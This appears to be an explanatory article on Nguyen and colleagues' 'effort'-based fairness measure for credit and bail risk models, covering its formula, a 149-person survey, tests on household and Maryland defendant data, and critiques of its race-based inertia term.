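Income can decelerate even while it rises. If someone earns $60,000, then $90,000, then $100,000, her raises shrink from $30,000 to $10,000. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use cumulative income, which goes from $60,000 to $150,000 to $250,000. It grows by $90,000 and then by $100,000, so its acceleration is $10,000, which equals her latest raise.

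With four years of data, they calculate

effort = m × σ(A),

where m is inertia, A is the average acceleration in units of $10,000, and σ(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−A)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For arrests, where a fall is desirable, they use 1 − σ(A) instead.

The average acceleration is half the difference between income in the fourth year and income in the second, so income in the first year has no effect on it. Someone who doubled her income between the first and second years and then kept it steady gets the same score as someone whose income never changed.

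### What 149 people judged to be fair

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the direction of change affects people's sense of fairness. They registered their hypotheses on January 10, 2025, and began recruiting online the next day. The final sample was 149 university graduates living in the United States. About half saw real records of defendants' arrests, and the rest saw real records of household income.

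Each participant looked at graphs covering four years. One person or household was the reference. Of the four others, one differed from it in trend, one in four-year total and one in both, while the fourth was a slightly altered, nearly identical copy. Participants rated how different each pair was in trend, in total and overall. They also gave the risk scores they considered fair, either for committing a violent crime on bail or for failing to pay a credit card balance.

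| Correlation between ratings | Arrests | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in trend and overall difference | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Difference in total and overall difference | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Difference in trend and gap in fair risk scores | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Difference in total and gap in fair risk scores | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The trend had the stronger correlation in every comparison, and the differences were statistically clear. Participants also cited the trend more often than the total when they explained their first set of risk scores in writing. About 42 per cent of these explanations mentioned only the trend, while 21 per cent of those about arrests and 16 per cent of those about income mentioned only the total.

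This is good evidence that people care about the direction of change, but weaker evidence that they care about effort. Participants were estimating risk, and a defendant whose arrests are rising may seem more likely to offend again. They also rated the trend just before they rated the overall difference, using graphs that made the trend easy to see. Participants had no information about childhood poverty or other disadvantages, so the experiment did not test the inertia half of the formula.

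It is also weak evidence of whether people think a feature should count against someone who couldn't control it. The graphs did not show why an income fell. A few participants raised the question, and one suggested that someone in the household might have retired or lost a job. A better test would show participants the same fall in income with different causes, such as a factory closure and a decision to work less, and ask whether a lender may use the fall in each case.

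### Giving disadvantage a number

The inertia term is the least convincing part of the measure. Nguyen and colleagues would like to base it on each person's childhood poverty, but their data sets don't include that, so they use race as a stand-in, which they call imperfect. A person's inertia is the 2012 child poverty rate for their racial group divided by the highest group's rate, which was 39 per cent for Black children. Inertia is therefore 1 for every Black person and 13/39, or one-third, for every white person.

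Since σ is always below 1, no white household can have an effort score above one-third. The formula gives these scores:

| Change in income between the second and fourth years | White household | Black household |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of $20,000 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| No change | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Rise of $20,000 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

A Black household whose income fell by $20,000 scores higher than a white household whose income rose by $20,000. Few people would accept this ranking as a measure of how hard anyone tried. This ranking results partly from the choice of σ, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced so that a fall in income would not count as worse for disadvantaged people than for others.

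Racial averages also misdescribe individuals. The 13 per cent of white children who grew up poor are given low inertia, while the 61 per cent of Black children who did not grow up poor are given the highest inertia. The rates come from 2012, when the adults in the survey had mostly finished growing up.

Using data on each person's childhood would be fairer, but a lender would have to ask for private information that is difficult to check, and applicants would have a reason to exaggerate. Someone would also have to estimate how much childhood poverty limits a person's ability to raise their income, compared with disability, discrimination or a parent's illness. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an organisation could choose which disadvantages and years to include so that its own model looks fair.

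### Scores for real households and defendants

Nguyen and colleagues calculated their measures for 704 American households surveyed each year from 2019 to 2022. They trained three models to predict whether a household would have trouble with credit card payments. The survey question was whether people had carried an unpaid balance, which is not the same as default because someone can carry a balance while making every minimum payment on time.

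The first measure compares pairs of people. It combines the differences in their effort scores and total incomes into one distance, and their predicted risks should differ by no more than that distance. Suppose two households have the same total income, their effort scores differ by 0.2, and the two differences have equal weight. The distance is √(0.5 × 0.2²), or about 0.14, so their predicted risks may differ by up to 14 percentage points. A perfect score is 1, and each pair that exceeds the limit lowers it. With equal weights, a random forest scored 0.91, logistic regression 0.88 and XGBoost 0.80. But a model that predicted the same risk for everyone would score 1, so a high score may only mean that the model barely distinguishes between people.

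The second measure sorts people into bands of similar effort and compares the average predicted risk of different groups within each band. When effort was ignored, the random forest treated men and women almost identically, but in the effort bands from 0.4 to 0.6 it was among the least equal models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an auditor concerned about equality between the sexes might prefer XGBoost.

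The inertia term keeps white and Asian households' scores from exceeding 0.36, so those bands contain neither group. The finding concerns only men and women in the remaining racial groups. Comparisons by race have a worse problem. In the band from 0.2 to 0.3, white households' incomes had risen by roughly $8,000 to $44,000 over two years, while Black households' incomes had fallen by roughly $17,000 to $28,000. A gap in predicted risk between the two groups could reflect those opposite trends instead of unfair treatment.

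For Maryland defendants, the models predicted arrest for a violent offence within a year, and the individual scores ranged only from 0.93 to 0.95. Effort meant a fall in the number of arrests. A defendant arrested once every year gets the same effort score as someone of the same race arrested five times every year, although the fairness measure for individuals also takes the total number of arrests into account. Arrests can also fall because police patrol a neighbourhood less, even if nobody there has tried to change.

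Nguyen and colleagues' measures require similar treatment for people with similar effort, but leave open how to treat people whose effort differs. The researchers do not claim that people who make more effort should always get better decisions.

### People with the least room to change

Measures of future effort have a different weakness. They can overlook that the people who most need to change their features may be least able to. Suppose neither of the two loan applicants can work more than 45 hours a week. The first could earn up to $90,000, but the second could earn only $36,000 at her current wage, less than the $40,000 she needs. Equal improvability with a budget of $10,000 would still count both as able to qualify.

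Advice about recourse doesn't solve this for the second applicant. She already works full time and has fewer free hours to retrain, look for a better job or find out which changes the lender would reward. If she doesn't follow the advice, the lender might conclude that she didn't try. Offering everyone the same advice can therefore widen the gap between people who have spare time and money and people who don't.

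A measure could allow for this by giving people with less spare capacity a smaller effort budget, but someone would have to find out how much capacity they have. The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Norman Daniels have objected that judging people's responsibility in this way is intrusive and demeaning. Roemer replies that a policymaker can collect private details from a small random sample and use them to set a policy for everyone. An auditor could do the same in lending by asking a sample of rejected applicants about their wages, working hours and caring duties. This would show whether the same $10,000 raise takes more work in one group than in another, without requiring every loan applicant to disclose these details.
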